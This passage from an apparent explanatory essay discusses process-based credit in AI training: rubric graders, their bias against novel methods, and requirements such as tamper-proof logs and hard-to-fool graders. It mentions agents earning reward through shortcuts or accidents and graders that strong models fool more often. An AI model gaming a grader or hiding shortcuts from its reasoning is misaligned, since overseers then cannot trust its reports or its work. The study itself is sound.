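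Mang and colleagues anticipated the objection and told Gemini to write rubrics that any valid method could satisfy. For example, a requirement to show that a divisor isn't zero applies to every solution that divides. This answers part of the objection, since a list of forbidden mistakes leaves more freedom than a model solution. But they also discarded every problem that Gemini answered incorrectly, so the rubrics leave out the problems where new methods matter most. They admit that their grader stays fixed while the model improves, so it may undervalue new but valid reasoning, and they suggest updating the two together.

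Checks that don't rely on recognising a method avoid the objection. Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange. Rerunning an episode with variations, as in the date example, tests only whether the method still works. The reward for gathering evidence only partly avoids the objection, because its ideal player accepts any action as good as its own but can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

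How much the objection matters depends on the task. A school that uses a model to teach algebra needs the steps to be right and loses little if the model never finds an unusual proof. In research mathematics or drug design, an unfamiliar approach may be the main thing people want from the model.

### What process-sensitive credit requires

Credit that depends on the route needs four things, and they partly conflict.

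- A standard for acceptable routes. For the date program, "confirm the fault before editing" would catch the accident. It would miss the quirk, because the agent that counted seconds had correctly found the faulty function. Catching the quirk takes a further rule, that the repair must not depend on the machine's settings, and somebody has to think of it beforehand.
- A truthful record of the route. Logs that the agent can't edit are better than its own account. If people rely on its written reasoning to detect shortcuts, a penalty on that reasoning makes it less useful to them.
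- A grader that is hard to satisfy wrongly, even after thousands of updates against it. Measuring its accuracy once isn't enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.
- Tolerance of unfamiliar methods. A grader could have a third verdict, "undecided", and let a right answer by a strange route keep its outcome credit until someone has examined it. Any accident that the grader can't classify would then keep its credit as well.
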